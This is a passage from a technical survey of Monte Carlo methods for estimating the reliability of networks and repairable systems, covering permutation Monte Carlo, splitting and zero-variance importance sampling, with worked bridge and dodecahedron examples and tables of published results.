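If all edges have the same q, the relative error stays bounded in any network. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of edge-disjoint paths equals k, the number of edges in the smallest cut, so H is of order qᵏ, like U. If the disjoint cuts also include every smallest cut, U − L is of a higher order and the relative error tends to zero.

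The dodecahedron's smallest cuts, the three edges at each terminal, do not overlap. With these two cuts and three disjoint paths of five edges each, the estimator's relative variance is about 185q when the edge failure probability q is small. At q = 0.01 it is 1.7, compared with 485,000 for crude Monte Carlo. When a network's smallest cuts overlap, no disjoint collection can include them all, so good results on the dodecahedron are weak evidence that the method works on such networks.

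### Permutation Monte Carlo

In *Estimation of Network Reliability Using Graph Evolution Models*, Elperin, Gertsbakh and Lomonosov (1991) added an artificial time to the network model. All edges are down at time 0. Edge e comes up after an exponentially distributed time with rate λₑ = −ln qₑ, where qₑ is its failure probability in the original network, and then stays up. The probability that it is still down at time 1 is exp(−λₑ) = qₑ, so the state of the network at time 1 has the same distribution as the original network.

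Permutation Monte Carlo samples the order in which the edges come up and computes the rest exactly:

1. Draw the order one edge at a time. The next edge is e with probability λₑ divided by the total rate of all edges still down.
2. Stop when the terminals connect. Let r be the number of edges that this took.
3. Compute the probability that the r-th edge comes up after time 1, given the order.

In the third step, the waiting times between repairs are independent exponentials with rates Λ₁ > Λ₂ > … > Λᵣ, where Λᵢ is the total rate of the edges still down before the i-th repair. The probability that their sum exceeds 1 is

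Σᵢ exp(−Λᵢ) Πⱼ≠ᵢ Λⱼ/(Λⱼ − Λᵢ).

This number is the 0 or 1 result of a crude Monte Carlo run, averaged over all repair times compatible with the order, so its variance is never higher than that of the crude result.

In the bridge with equal edges, all 120 orders are equally likely. Two of the ten pairs of edges connect s to t, as do eight of the ten triples and every set of four. The terminals therefore connect at the second repair with probability 1/5, at the third with probability 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, and at the fourth with probability 1/5. With equal edges, the order carries no information about how many edges are up at time 1, and that number has a binomial distribution. The third column gives the probability that fewer than r edges are up:

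| Terminals connect at | Probability | Value that the run returns | Value at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second repair | 1/5 | 5q⁴ − 4q⁵ | 4.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third repair | 3/5 | 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵ | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fourth repair | 1/5 | 10q² − 20q³ + 15q⁴ − 4q⁵ | 9.80 × 10⁻⁴ |

Weighting the values by their probabilities gives 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵, the exact answer.

The last row contributes most of the second moment, ⅕ × (10q²)² = 20q⁴. Dividing by U² ≈ 4q⁴ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance that tends to 4 as q tends to zero. The relative variance of crude Monte Carlo is about 1/(2q²). At q = 0.01, permutation Monte Carlo needs 371 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 495,000 for crude Monte Carlo.

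The limit is higher for larger networks. Suppose that a network has m equal edges and that c of its cuts have the smallest size, k. The terminals connect as late as possible when the last k edges in the order form one of these cuts. This has probability c divided by the number of sets of k edges, written C(m, k), and the run then returns about C(m, k)qᵏ. The relative variance therefore tends to C(m, k)/c − 1:

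| Network | Edges | Smallest cuts | Limit of the relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | 2 cuts of 2 edges | 4 |
| 4 × 4 lattice, opposite corners | 24 | 2 cuts of 2 edges | 137 |
| 6 × 6 lattice, opposite corners | 60 | 2 cuts of 2 edges | 884 |
| Dodecahedron | 30 | 2 cuts of 3 edges | 2,029 |

For the dodecahedron, this is a relative error of 45 per run. Elperin and colleagues measured 34 at q = 0.05 and 43 at q = 0.02, using a version in which edges fail one by one instead of coming up one by one. The two versions give the same estimator when all edges are equally reliable.

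### Merging redundant edges

Once two nodes are connected, another edge between them makes no difference. Elperin and colleagues therefore merge connected nodes and drop any edge whose two ends have merged. Later papers call this variant the turnip.

In the bridge, suppose that sa comes up first and ab second. Then s, a and b form one group, so sb is redundant. Only at and bt still matter, and either of them completes the connection. The waiting times have rates 5λ, 4λ and 2λ, where λ = −ln q, and the formula gives a value of

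(10/3)q² − 5q⁴ + (8/3)q⁵.

Three fifths of the runs return this value. Another fifth connect with rates 5λ, 4λ and 3λ, and the last fifth with only 5λ and 4λ. These return the values in the earlier table for the third and second repair, respectively, and the weighted average of all three values is again the exact polynomial. The largest value is now about 3.3q² and occurs in 60% of the runs, whereas before it was 10q² and occurred in 20%. The relative variance tends to 2/3 instead of 4.

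Merging helps far more on the dodecahedron, where it lowered the relative error of one run from 43 to 4.1 at q = 0.02. It also works well on dense networks. On a complete graph of 25 nodes with q = 0.55, where failure means some node is cut off, one run had a relative error of 0.50. At equal computing time, the method was about 47,000 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo.

Elperin and colleagues asked whether some constant limits the relative error for networks of every size. Vaisman, Kroese and Gertsbakh (2016), in *Splitting Sequential Monte Carlo for Efficient Unreliability Estimation of Highly Reliable Networks*, describe a family of networks for which the relative error grows exponentially. A direct edge and n separate two-edge routes join the terminals. No edge becomes redundant before the terminals connect, so merging changes nothing. A smallest cut contains the direct edge and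 one edge from each route, so there are 2ⁿ such cuts. For n = 50, the formula C(m, k)/c gives a limiting relative variance of about 1.8 × 10¹⁴.

At q = 0.1, the exact unreliability of this network is 0.1 × 0.19⁵⁰ = 8.66 × 10⁻³⁸. With 100,000 runs, Vaisman and colleagues obtained 1.93 × 10⁻⁴¹, about 4,500 times too low, with a computed relative error of 76.5%. The terminals connect after 12 repairs on average, but most of the unreliability comes from repair orders that need more than 40 repairs, which have a total probability below one in a million.

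### Equal and unequal edges

For a fixed network, the relative error stays bounded if no order's probability approaches zero as failures become rarer. Suppose that an order has probability p and returns the value W. No run returns a negative value, so U is at least pW, and W is at most U/p. If p stays above some positive constant for every order, W is at most a constant multiple of U, which bounds the relative error. *Reliability Estimation for Networks with Minimal Flow Demand and Random Link Capacities* (Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, 2018) uses this argument for a broader class of networks, in which each edge has a random capacity.

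The probability of a repair order depends only on the ratios between the repair rates, which stay moderate because each rate is the negative logarithm of a failure probability. If edge e fails with probability aₑε^dₑ, its rate is dₑ ln(1/ε) − ln aₑ, so the ratio of two rates approaches the ratio of their exponents as ε → 0. For example, the rates of edges that fail with probabilities 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸ differ only by a factor of four. Permutation Monte Carlo therefore has bounded relative error even if failure probabilities are different powers of ε, whereas simple failure biasing can lose this property in repairable systems with such differences.

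The bound breaks down if some edges stay unreliable while others become nearly perfect. Take a triangle with a direct edge between the terminals that fails with probability ε, and a second route of two edges that each fail with probability ½. The exact unreliability is ¾ε. Let k = log₂(1/ε), so that the direct edge has k times the repair rate of each of the others. It comes up first with probability k/(k + 2), and the run returns ε/4. Otherwise the run returns (k + 3)ε/4. The average is ¾ε, and the relative variance is exactly

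2k/9 = (2/9) log₂(1/ε).

This grows without limit, though slowly. At ε = 10⁻⁹ it is only 6.6.

Merging makes no difference in the triangle, so this example contradicts the claim by Elperin and colleagues that the relative error of the merging method has a uniform bound for all edge probabilities in a given network. Their proof fixes the ratios between the rates and shows that the relative variance has a finite limit as the rates grow together. In the triangle that limit is k/2, which grows without bound as k increases.

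In larger networks, several unreliable edges may have to come up before any reliable one, and the relative variance can then grow as a higher power of the logarithm. Vaisman and colleagues replaced the two-edge route with three dodecahedra in series whose edges fail with probability 0.4. The network's exact unreliability is about 0.812 times the failure probability of the direct edge. With 60,000 runs, the merging method became very inaccurate once the direct edge's failure probability fell to 10⁻⁹.

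They also tested a single dodecahedron with neighbouring terminals. Each of the five edges of a pentagon containing both terminals fails with a small probability q, and each of the other 25 edges fails with probability ½. The terminals are disconnected only if the direct edge and at least one of the other four pentagon edges fail, so U is of order q². The comparison method, split-turnip, builds many orders in parallel and duplicates the unfinished ones whenever others connect the terminals.

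| q | Merging, 600,000 runs | Computed relative error | Split-turnip | Computed relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.24 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 3.24 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.30 × 10⁻¹² | 42.5% | 3.24 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.94 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 48.2% | 3.24 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.8% |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.85 × 10⁻²⁵ | 50.7% | 3.24 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.35 × 10⁻³¹ | 58.1% | 3.24 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0% |

The split-turnip estimates all agree with 3.24q². The merging estimate is too high by half at q = 10⁻⁹ and too low by a factor of five at q = 10⁻¹⁵. On the network with 50 two-edge routes, split-turnip gave 8.67 × 10⁻³⁸ with a relative error of 2.5%.

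### Recursive variance reduction

Héctor Cancela and Mohamed El Khadiri did without artificial time in *A Recursive Variance-Reduction Algorithm for Estimating Communication-Network Reliability* (1995). Their method repeatedly removes the part of the failure probability that a single cut accounts for:

1. Choose a cut with edges e₁, …, eₖ and compute the probability Q that all of them are down.
2. For the remaining cases, draw the first edge in the list that works. It is eⱼ with probability q₁…qⱼ₋₁(1 − qⱼ)/(1 − Q).
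3. Delete the edges before eⱼ, merge the two ends of eⱼ, and repeat on the smaller network.

If Y(G) is the value of a run on network G and G′ is the smaller network, then

Y(G) = Q + (1 − Q) Y(G′).

The recursion ends with 0 if the terminals have merged and with 1 if no path is left between them.

In the bridge network, the first cut is {sa, sb}, which contributes q². Whichever of its edges works first, {at, bt} is a cut of the smaller network and contributes (1 − q²)q². Every run therefore returns at least 2q² − q⁴, which is 99% of the answer at q = 0.01. With probability 2q/(1 + q)², two parallel edges still separate the terminals and add (1 − q²)²q². Otherwise the run adds nothing more. The mean is the exact unreliability polynomial, and the relative variance falls like q/2 as q goes to 0.

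The method does not always do this well. In a triangle whose three edges each fail with probability q, let A be the direct edge and let B and C form the other route. Both {A, B} and {A, C} are smallest cuts. Suppose the method starts with {A, B}. If it lists A first, {A, C} contributes only in runs where A is down, which happens with probability about q, and the relative variance grows like 1/(4q) as q shrinks. If it lists B first, nearly every run includes {A, C}, and the relative variance falls like q/4. At q = 0.01, the relative variance is about 25 with A first and 0.0025 with B first. Later versions use importance sampling to guarantee bounded relative error.

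### Cross-entropy methods

Another approach keeps the edges independent but changes their failure probabilities. The cross-entropy method chooses the new probabilities to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the zero-variance distribution and the sampling distribution. Each edge's new failure probability is then its probability of being down given that the network has failed.

In the bridge at q = 0.01, this is 50.5% for each outer edge and 2.0% for ab. The relative variance is 6.6, and it tends to 7 as q shrinks. It stays above zero because the edges are sampled independently, whereas when the network fails, usually both edges at s have failed or both edges at t have. Only about one sample in eight has exactly one of these pairs down and every other edge up.

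The conditional probabilities are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them from weighted failures in pilot runs, usually raising the failure probabilities in stages. A poor pilot can badly bias the final estimate. If sa and sb were down in every pilot failure, the rule would set the failure probabilities of those two edges to 1. The main simulation would then never produce a failure in which at and bt are down but sa or sb works, and its estimate would converge to q², about half the true value.

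In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Network Reliability Estimation* (2005), Kin-Ping Hui, Nigel Bean and colleagues combined the cross-entropy method with crude, permutation and merging estimators, and reported a speed-up over all three.

### Generalized splitting

Permutation Monte Carlo works poorly when the important orders are rare. *Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting* (Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues, 2013) keeps the artificial time but approaches the rare event in stages. Murray and Cancela (2008) had already adapted splitting to the two-terminal problem, with relative errors of a few percent over many orders of magnitude.

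S is the time at which the terminals first connect, and the network is down in the original problem exactly when S > 1. The levels 0 < γ₁ < … < γ_τ = 1 are chosen so that a state that has passed one level passes the next with probability about ½. For the bridge at q = 0.01, each edge is still down at time γ with probability 0.01^γ, and the network is down with probability ½ when this equals ½. So γ₁ = ln 2/ln 100 ≈ 0.15. Reaching time 1 takes eleven steps with probability ½ and a last step with probability 0.41, so τ = 12.

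One run of the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a repair time for every edge. If S ≤ γ₁, the run ends with the value 0.
2. If S > γ₁, redraw the repair times one edge at a time, keeping S above γ₁ throughout. Do this twice in succession and save the state after each pass.
3. Keep those of the two states for which S > γ₂, and repeat the procedure from each of them for the next level.
4. Count the states N that pass the last level, and return N/2^(τ−1).

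The second step redraws the repair times with a form of Gibbs sampling, which draws one variable at a time from its distribution given the others. If the terminals would still be disconnected at time γ₁ even with edge e up from the start, e's new repair time is drawn from its original exponential distribution. Otherwise, e must stay down past γ₁. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, e's new repair time is then γ₁ plus a draw from that same distribution.

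The generalized splitting estimator is unbiased, even though the states within a run are dependent. Each level doubles the number of surviving states and then removes about half of them, so the expected number stays roughly constant but its variance grows with each level. In an idealized version with independent copies and exact halving, the relative variance equals the number of levels, about log₂(1/U). Generalized splitting therefore does not have bounded relative error, and its computing time also grows with the number of levels.

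The relative variance of one run on the bridge, without counting computing time, is:

| Method | At q = 0.01 | As q tends to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 4,951 | grows like 1/(2q²) |
| Disjoint paths and cuts | 0.0093 | falls like q |
| Permutation Monte Carlo | 3.71 | tends to 4 |
| Permutation with merging | 0.63 | tends to 2/3 |
| Recursive variance reduction | 0.0047 | falls like q/2 |
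| Cross-entropy, independent edges | 6.6 | tends to 7 |
| Generalized splitting, idealized | about 12 | grows like log₂(1/U) |

Splitting comes last among the special methods on this tiny network, but it can come first on larger ones.

### Results on the dodecahedron

Elperin and colleagues compared their merging method with Fishman's four methods on the dodecahedron. The entries show efficiency relative to crude Monte Carlo, counting computing time, so a value below 1 means that crude sampling is better:

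| Method | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagger sampling | 1.56 | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| Sequential construction | 0.68 | 1.40 | 2.71 |
| Permutation with merging | 0.67 | 8.8 | 55.7 |
| Disjoint paths and cuts | 0.56 | 12.3 | 136 |
| Failure sets | 0.05 | 70.3 | 3,714 |

When half the edges are down, only dagger sampling is worth using, though it gains little at any q. The failure-set method performs best by far for rarer failures, but it needs a list of cuts, which can be too long to store for a large network. The merging method needs no such list, and at q = 0.02 it was 495 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo. At that q, 10,000 runs gave an estimate of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 4%, while the expansion 2q³ + 6q⁴ + 18q⁵ gives 1.70 × 10⁻⁵.

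Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin compared permutation Monte Carlo with generalized splitting at much lower probabilities. Their dodecahedron network fails if it cannot carry 5 units between two opposite corners, the terminals. Each edge has capacity 3, 2, 1 or 0 with probability ε, 0.7ε, 0.49ε or 0.343ε respectively, and capacity 4 otherwise. When ε is small, the network fails mainly because two of the three edges at a terminal have capacity 0. There are six such pairs, so the unreliability U is approximately 6 × 0.343²ε² = 0.7059ε².

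The relative errors in the table are for 50,000 runs. The times follow from the published work-normalized relative variances.

| ε | Permutation: relative error | Seconds | Work-normalized | Splitting: relative error | Seconds | Work-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 8.6% | 25 | 0.185 | 4.0% | 20 | 0.031 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.2% | 26 | 0.137 | 4.3% | 24 | 0.045 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 26 | 0.114 | 4.6% | 29 | 0.060 |
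| 10⁻⁷ | 6.0% | 25 | 0.090 | 5.2% | 33 | 0.088 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.9% | 25 | 0.086 | 5.0% | 43 | 0.106 |

Splitting is about six times as efficient as permutation Monte Carlo at ε = 10⁻⁴, where U is 7 × 10⁻⁹, and permutation Monte Carlo becomes more efficient only when U is below 10⁻¹⁴. A variant of permutation Monte Carlo that discards useless capacity increases, much as merging discards redundant edges, becomes more efficient than splitting once U falls below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper describes the relative error of splitting as roughly proportional to −log U, but in these results the error grew by only about a quarter while −log U doubled.

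All ten published estimates lie within 0.3% of the known answer, 0.7059ε², which would be extremely unlikely if their relative errors were 4% to 9%. The published averages probably come from more runs than the relative errors do. This does not affect the comparison between the two methods if both sets of relative errors refer to the same number of runs.

### Lattices and larger networks

In the same study, a 4 × 4 lattice had edge capacities up to 8 and a demand of 10 units between opposite corners. One badly degraded edge at a corner is enough to cause failure, so U ≈ 0.2986ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, splitting took about 9 seconds to reach a relative error of 3.4%, and permutation Monte Carlo took about 32 seconds to reach 3.2%. At ε = 10⁻⁸, splitting had only a small advantage, taking about 15 seconds for a relative error of 4.3%, compared with about 25 seconds for 3.7%. On a 6 × 6 lattice with 60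 edges, splitting had the best work-normalized variance at every ε tested, although the permutation variant with the most thorough filtering had the smallest relative error.

In *Principled Network Reliability Approximation*, Paredes, Dueñas-Osorio and colleagues (2019) tested merging, split-turnip, generalized splitting and recursive variance reduction on square grids. They used decision diagrams to compute exact answers for grids of up to 10 × 10 nodes, with edge failure probabilities from ½ down to 2⁻¹⁵. With a nominal sample size of 10,000, most two-terminal estimates were within 20% of the exact value.

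Recursive variance reduction clearly performed best for the rarest failures. Its error fell to the limits of computer arithmetic, and it was more than 10⁷ times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo. Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the grids having only two to four most likely cuts, all of which the recursion finds. They expect it to perform less well when larger cuts contribute much of the unreliability. Extra terminals also slow it down, because it must search for more minimum cuts.

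Merging and split-turnip use a formula for the sum of waiting times whose terms alternate in sign and can have huge coefficients, so rounding errors can exceed the result. A matrix exponential avoids this, but the number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the matrix size. This is why computing time jumped between the 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids in the grid tests.

The other methods' advantage over crude Monte Carlo shrank as the grids grew. On a sparse network, a crude run takes time proportional to the number of nodes, while a run of the other methods takes time at least proportional to the square of that number. At an edge failure probability of 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, some of them were already less efficient than crude Monte Carlo. If the edge probabilities stay fixed, crude Monte Carlo is more efficient than all of them on a large enough grid.

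Large networks can also have tiny failure probabilities even if individual edges are not very reliable, because they have a huge number of alternative paths. Crude Monte Carlo is impractical for these networks, and permutation Monte Carlo seldom samples the orders that matter. In *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula*, Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2015) call generalized splitting the best method they know for such cases, and report that it works with several thousand edges and unreliabilities below 10⁻¹⁵. The method needs a preliminary run to set the levels, and Paredes and colleagues note that there is no formal rule for how large that run should be when even the order of magnitude of U is unknown.

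## Importance sampling guided by likely failure paths and small cuts, 1992 to 2018

Balanced failure biasing makes every possible failure equally likely, whether or not it brings the system closer to going down. A more selective approach starts from the zero-variance distribution, under which every run returns the exact answer, and replaces its unknown quantities with estimates based on likely failure paths or small cuts.

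### The zero-variance distribution, one jump at a time

For a repairable system, let u(x) again be the probability that the system, now in state x, fails before every component works again, and write u(s) = π for the start of the cycle. The zero-variance distribution multiplies each jump probability by the failure probability from the next state and renormalizes:

q(x, z) = p(x, z) u(z) / u(x).

These probabilities add up to 1 because u(x) = Σ p(x, z) u(z). The likelihood ratio of one jump is p/q = u(x)/u(z), so for a path that goes from s through states x₁, …, xₖ to system failure, the product is

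[u(s)/u(x₁)] × [u(x₁)/u(x₂)] × … × [u(xₖ)/1] = π.

Everything between the first and last terms cancels, so each run returns π. No run ends in full repair, because u is 0 there. Loops also cancel, because u is the same each time a run visits a given state.

The formula can't be used directly because it requires u for every state, including π itself. But an approximation v can take the place of u:

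q(x, z) = p(x, z) v(z) / Σ p(x, z′) v(z′).

The estimate is unbiased for any v that is positive wherever failure is still possible. A rough v can be enough because only the relative weights of the possible next jumps matter.

Take the system with one running machine and two idle spares, where the exact values are u₁ = ε²/(1 + ε + ε²) with one machine down and u₂ = ε(1 + ε)/(1 + ε + ε²) with two. Replace them with their leading terms, ε² and ε. At ε = 0.1 the first is 11% too high. With one machine down, the next event under the new distribution is always a failure, because a repair would end the cycle. With two down, it is a failure with probability 1/(1 + ε), or 90.9%, when the ideal value is 91.7%. Adding up p²/q over all paths gives a relative variance of

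(ε³ + ε⁴)/(1 + 2ε + 3ε² + ε³),

which is 0.0009 at ε = 0.1. An error of 11% in v therefore causes a relative error of only 3% in a single run. L'Ecuyer (2011), in *Approximate Zero-Variance Simulation in Rare Event Settings*, analyzes longer chains of this kind. With the leading-term approximation, the relative error vanishes if failures become rarer while the number of machines stays fixed. If the number of machines grows instead, it is only bounded.

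In *Approximate zero-variance Monte Carlo estimation of Markovian unreliability*, Delcoux, Labeau and Devooght rewrote the reliability equations as a particle-transport problem so that they could adapt an already well-known zero-variance scheme.

A zero-variance simulation can also run forever. L'Ecuyer gives the example of estimating how many steps a chain takes before it stops, when the final step counts as zero. Under the ideal distribution, the chain never takes that step, so a run never ends. He fixes this by counting the final step as a small amount and subtracting that amount from the result.

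### From failure distance to the most likely path

Carrasco used the distance to system failure to guide importance sampling in *Failure distance based simulation of repairable fault-tolerant systems* (1992). According to Reijsbergen and colleagues, the method computes this distance from the minimal cuts of the system's fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that bring the system down. It then applies failure biasing only to component failures that shorten this distance.

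The A-and-B system is down when B and at least one of the four A components are down. With one A down, the distance is 1, because B's failure would bring the system down. Losing another A leaves the distance at 1, so the method raises only the probability of losing B. Under simple biasing, nearly all the failures simulated at this point are further A failures, which bring the system no closer to going down. But the first failure of a cycle shortens the distance whether it is an A or B. If A and B failures keep their original proportions, B fails first with a probability of only about ε/4, so the path "B then A" stays rare and the relative error is still unbounded. In 2006 Carrasco extended the approach to unbalanced systems like this one. Both versions require independent component types and no high-probability cycles.

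L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, returned to the zero-variance formula and set v(x) to the probability of the most likely path from x to system failure. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds this path if each jump of probability p has length −log p. They proved that the estimator has bounded relative error, and that the relative error vanishes if v(x) is instead the total probability of all dominant paths from x. Simple and balanced biasing cannot achieve vanishing relative error.

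A single path usually underestimates u, especially when the system is far from failure. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin corrected for this by raising v to a power slightly below 1. They chose the power so that the corrected value at the start matched a rough estimate of π from preliminary runs. In a refinement, the power approaches 1 as the system nears failure. The full paper, *Approximating Zero-Variance Importance Sampling in a Reliability Setting* (2009), uses a first round of importance sampling to improve v at a few selected states and interpolates between them.

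They tested the refined version on systems with three types of components, which fail at rates ε, 1.5ε and 2ε². The system is down when any type has fewer than two working components. Each estimate comes from about a million runs:

| Components per type | ε | Best estimate of π | Balanced biasing | Path-based method | Its relative error per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.04 |
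| 6 | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 64.5 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.78 |

In the last row, the balanced biasing estimate is about two trillion times too low. About 99% of π comes from runs in which eleven components of the second type fail in a row. With ρ = ½, balanced biasing samples that sequence with probability ⅓ × (1/6)¹⁰, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a million runs have less than a 1% chance of including it. The relative error is bounded, as Shahabuddin's theorem guarantees, but the bound exceeds 13,000. The uncorrected path-based approximation at the start was 3.5 × 10⁻²⁹, eleven times too low, but sampling guided by it still gave the right answer, with a computed relative error of 0.96 per run.

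On a computer model that Shahabuddin had used to illustrate balanced biasing, even the uncorrected path-based method had a variance about 25,000 times lower than balanced biasing did.

### Sampling the edges of a network in turn

The same formula works for a network if the simulation decides the edges one by one. Suppose that the states of edges 1 to i − 1 are known. Let U₀ be the network's unreliability given these states and that edge i is down, and U₁ the same if edge i works. The zero-variance distribution makes edge i fail with probability

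qᵢU₀ / [qᵢU₀ + (1 − qᵢ)U₁].

In *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation* (2011), L'Ecuyer, Rubino, Saggadi and Tuffin replaced each unknown U with the probability of the most probable minimal cut in the graph left after merging the endpoints of working edges and deleting failed edges. A maximum-flow algorithm finds this cut quickly if each edge i has a capacity proportional to −log qᵢ, which turns the product of failure probabilities into a sum.

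For the bridge at q = 0.01, the method compares with the ideal as follows:

| Edge and what is known | Sampled chance that it is down | Ideal chance |
|---|---|---|
| sa, nothing known | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| sb, with sa down | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| sb, with sa working | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| ab, with s connected only to a | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The only large discrepancy is in the third row. If sa works and sb is down, two cuts of two edges remain, {at, ab} and {at, bt}, and the method counts only one of them. This case is rare, so the relative variance is just 0.0094, and it shrinks in proportion to q. On this network, the method performs about as well as Fishman's bounds from disjoint paths and cuts.

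Tuffin (2016), in *Some applications of importance sampling to dependability analysis*, reports the results on the dodecahedron with 10,000 runs for each value of q:

| q | Estimate | 2q³ + 6q⁴ + 18q⁵ | Relative error per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 2.8960 × 10⁻³ | not accurate here | 1.2 |
| 10⁻² | 2.0678 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0618 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 10⁻³ | 2.0076 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0060 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.057 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.0007 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0006 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |

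The relative error falls by a factor of about seven between q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, and then by about √10 for each further tenfold drop in q. Searching for cuts makes a run take 16 times as long as a crude Monte Carlo run. After allowing for this, the method is about 15 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo at q = 0.1 and about a million times at q = 0.01.

Tuffin also describes simplifying edges in series or parallel before each search for a cut, which shortens the run and makes the approximation more accurate. At q = 0.01, this reduced the relative error on the dodecahedron from 0.17 to 0.10 and halved the computing time, making the method about five times as efficient. On the bridge, the variance is zero because, once the state of the first edge is known, the rest of the network reduces to a single edge with an exactly known failure probability.

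### When the relative error vanishes

Rai, Valenzuela and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation with Node Failures*, restate the conditions from the 2011 paper. For a partial state, in which the states of some edges are fixed, U is the true unreliability of the remaining network and Û is its approximation. The estimator has bounded relative error if, for every partial state, Û/U tends to a positive constant as ε → 0, though the constant can differ between partial states. Using the probability of the most probable cut as Û always meets this condition, because U is of the same order as that probability.

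For vanishing relative error, the additional requirement covers only those failed states of the network that the simulation does not make rare. At each edge on the way to such a state, one of the following must hold:

- Û/U has the same limit whether the edge works or is down.
- The outcome that the run takes has all the weight in the limit, and its Û/U tends to 1.

In the bridge, the first edge meets the first condition. If sa works, sb meets the second, because its failure has a negligible weight.

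A row of k edges in series, each with failure probability q, shows how the additional requirement can fail. The unreliability is about kq, because any one failure breaks the connection. But if the first edge works, the method counts only one of the other k − 1 cuts, so it makes the first edge fail with probability of about ½ instead of 1/k. If the first edge works, the second fails with probability ½, and so on. Adding up p²/q gives a relative variance that tends to

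(3 × 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2)/k² − 1.

This is 1/9 for three edges, 1.6 for six and about 3,900 for 20. The relative error is bounded for every k, but the bound grows exponentially as the row gets longer. Simplifying series edges would solve this particular case. So would a variant that L'Ecuyer describes, which adds the probabilities of several disjoint cuts.

Rai and colleagues tested a version for networks in which nodes fail instead of edges. One of their networks has 21 nodes and an unreliability of about 3ε, so it has three single points of failure. The formula for k = 3 predicts a relative error of √(1/9), or 0.33, per run. They measured 0.34 at ε = 10⁻³ and 0.33 at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, and every confidence interval contained the exact answer.

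They also applied the method to the data network of an urban train control system, which has 164 nodes. The relative error per run was about 2.1 at every ε. Each run took about 200 times as long as a crude Monte Carlo run, but at ε = 10⁻⁷, where the unreliability is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, the work-normalized variance was nearly seven billion times lower than with crude Monte Carlo.

Their dodecahedron results show that vanishing relative error can also be hard to measure. With a million runs, the computed relative error per run was 0.0745 at ε = 10⁻³ and 0.00656 at ε = 10⁻⁵, close to the expected decline with √ε. At ε = 10⁻⁷ it was 10⁻⁷, whereas the same trend would give about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The remaining variance probably comes from runs with probability of order ε, like the third row of the bridge table, and a million runs at ε = 10⁻⁷ would typically include none of them. Missing them hardly affects the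 estimate, but the published error is too small by a factor of several thousand.

### Path-ZVA

Reijsbergen and colleagues automated the path-based approach for repairable systems. Their method, Path-ZVA (for zero-variance approximation), needs only a description of the Markov chain and a power of ε for each jump. A search of the most relevant states comes before the simulation:

1. **Forward search.** Starting from the fully working state, the program finds the lowest power of ε with which the system can reach each state. This is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with the powers as distances. It stops after visiting every state that is no harder to reach than system failure.
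2. **Removal of cycles.** If the search finds a high-probability cycle, the program solves linear equations for the probabilities of leaving it by each exit. It then replaces the jumps inside the cycle with direct jumps to those exits.
3. **Backward search.** Starting from system failure, the program works back through the visited states to compute v for each.
4. **Simulation.** Runs use the zero-variance formula with v as long as they stay among the visited states. A run that leaves them continues with the original probabilities.

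When computing v, the program treats the states just outside the visited region as if they led straight to failure. This overstates their importance, but they are so hard to reach that the error does not affect the leading order.

In the deferred-repair system where balanced biasing failed, the second step removes the loop between the waiting state and the E failures. At ε = 0.01, a run that enters the waiting state leaves the loop when a second D fails (about 66% of the time), when E fails twice (33%), or when D fails while an E is down (0.6%). The simulation draws one of these outcomes directly instead of going round the loop dozens of times.

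The program can compute v in two ways. The simpler method sets v(x) = εᵈ, where d is the lowest power of ε among the paths from x to failure. The other sets v(x) to the total probability of all the dominant paths from x. Reijsbergen and colleagues proved that the simpler method gives bounded relative error and the other gives vanishing relative error. They also proved that the simpler method has bounded normal approximation whenever its relative error does not vanish.

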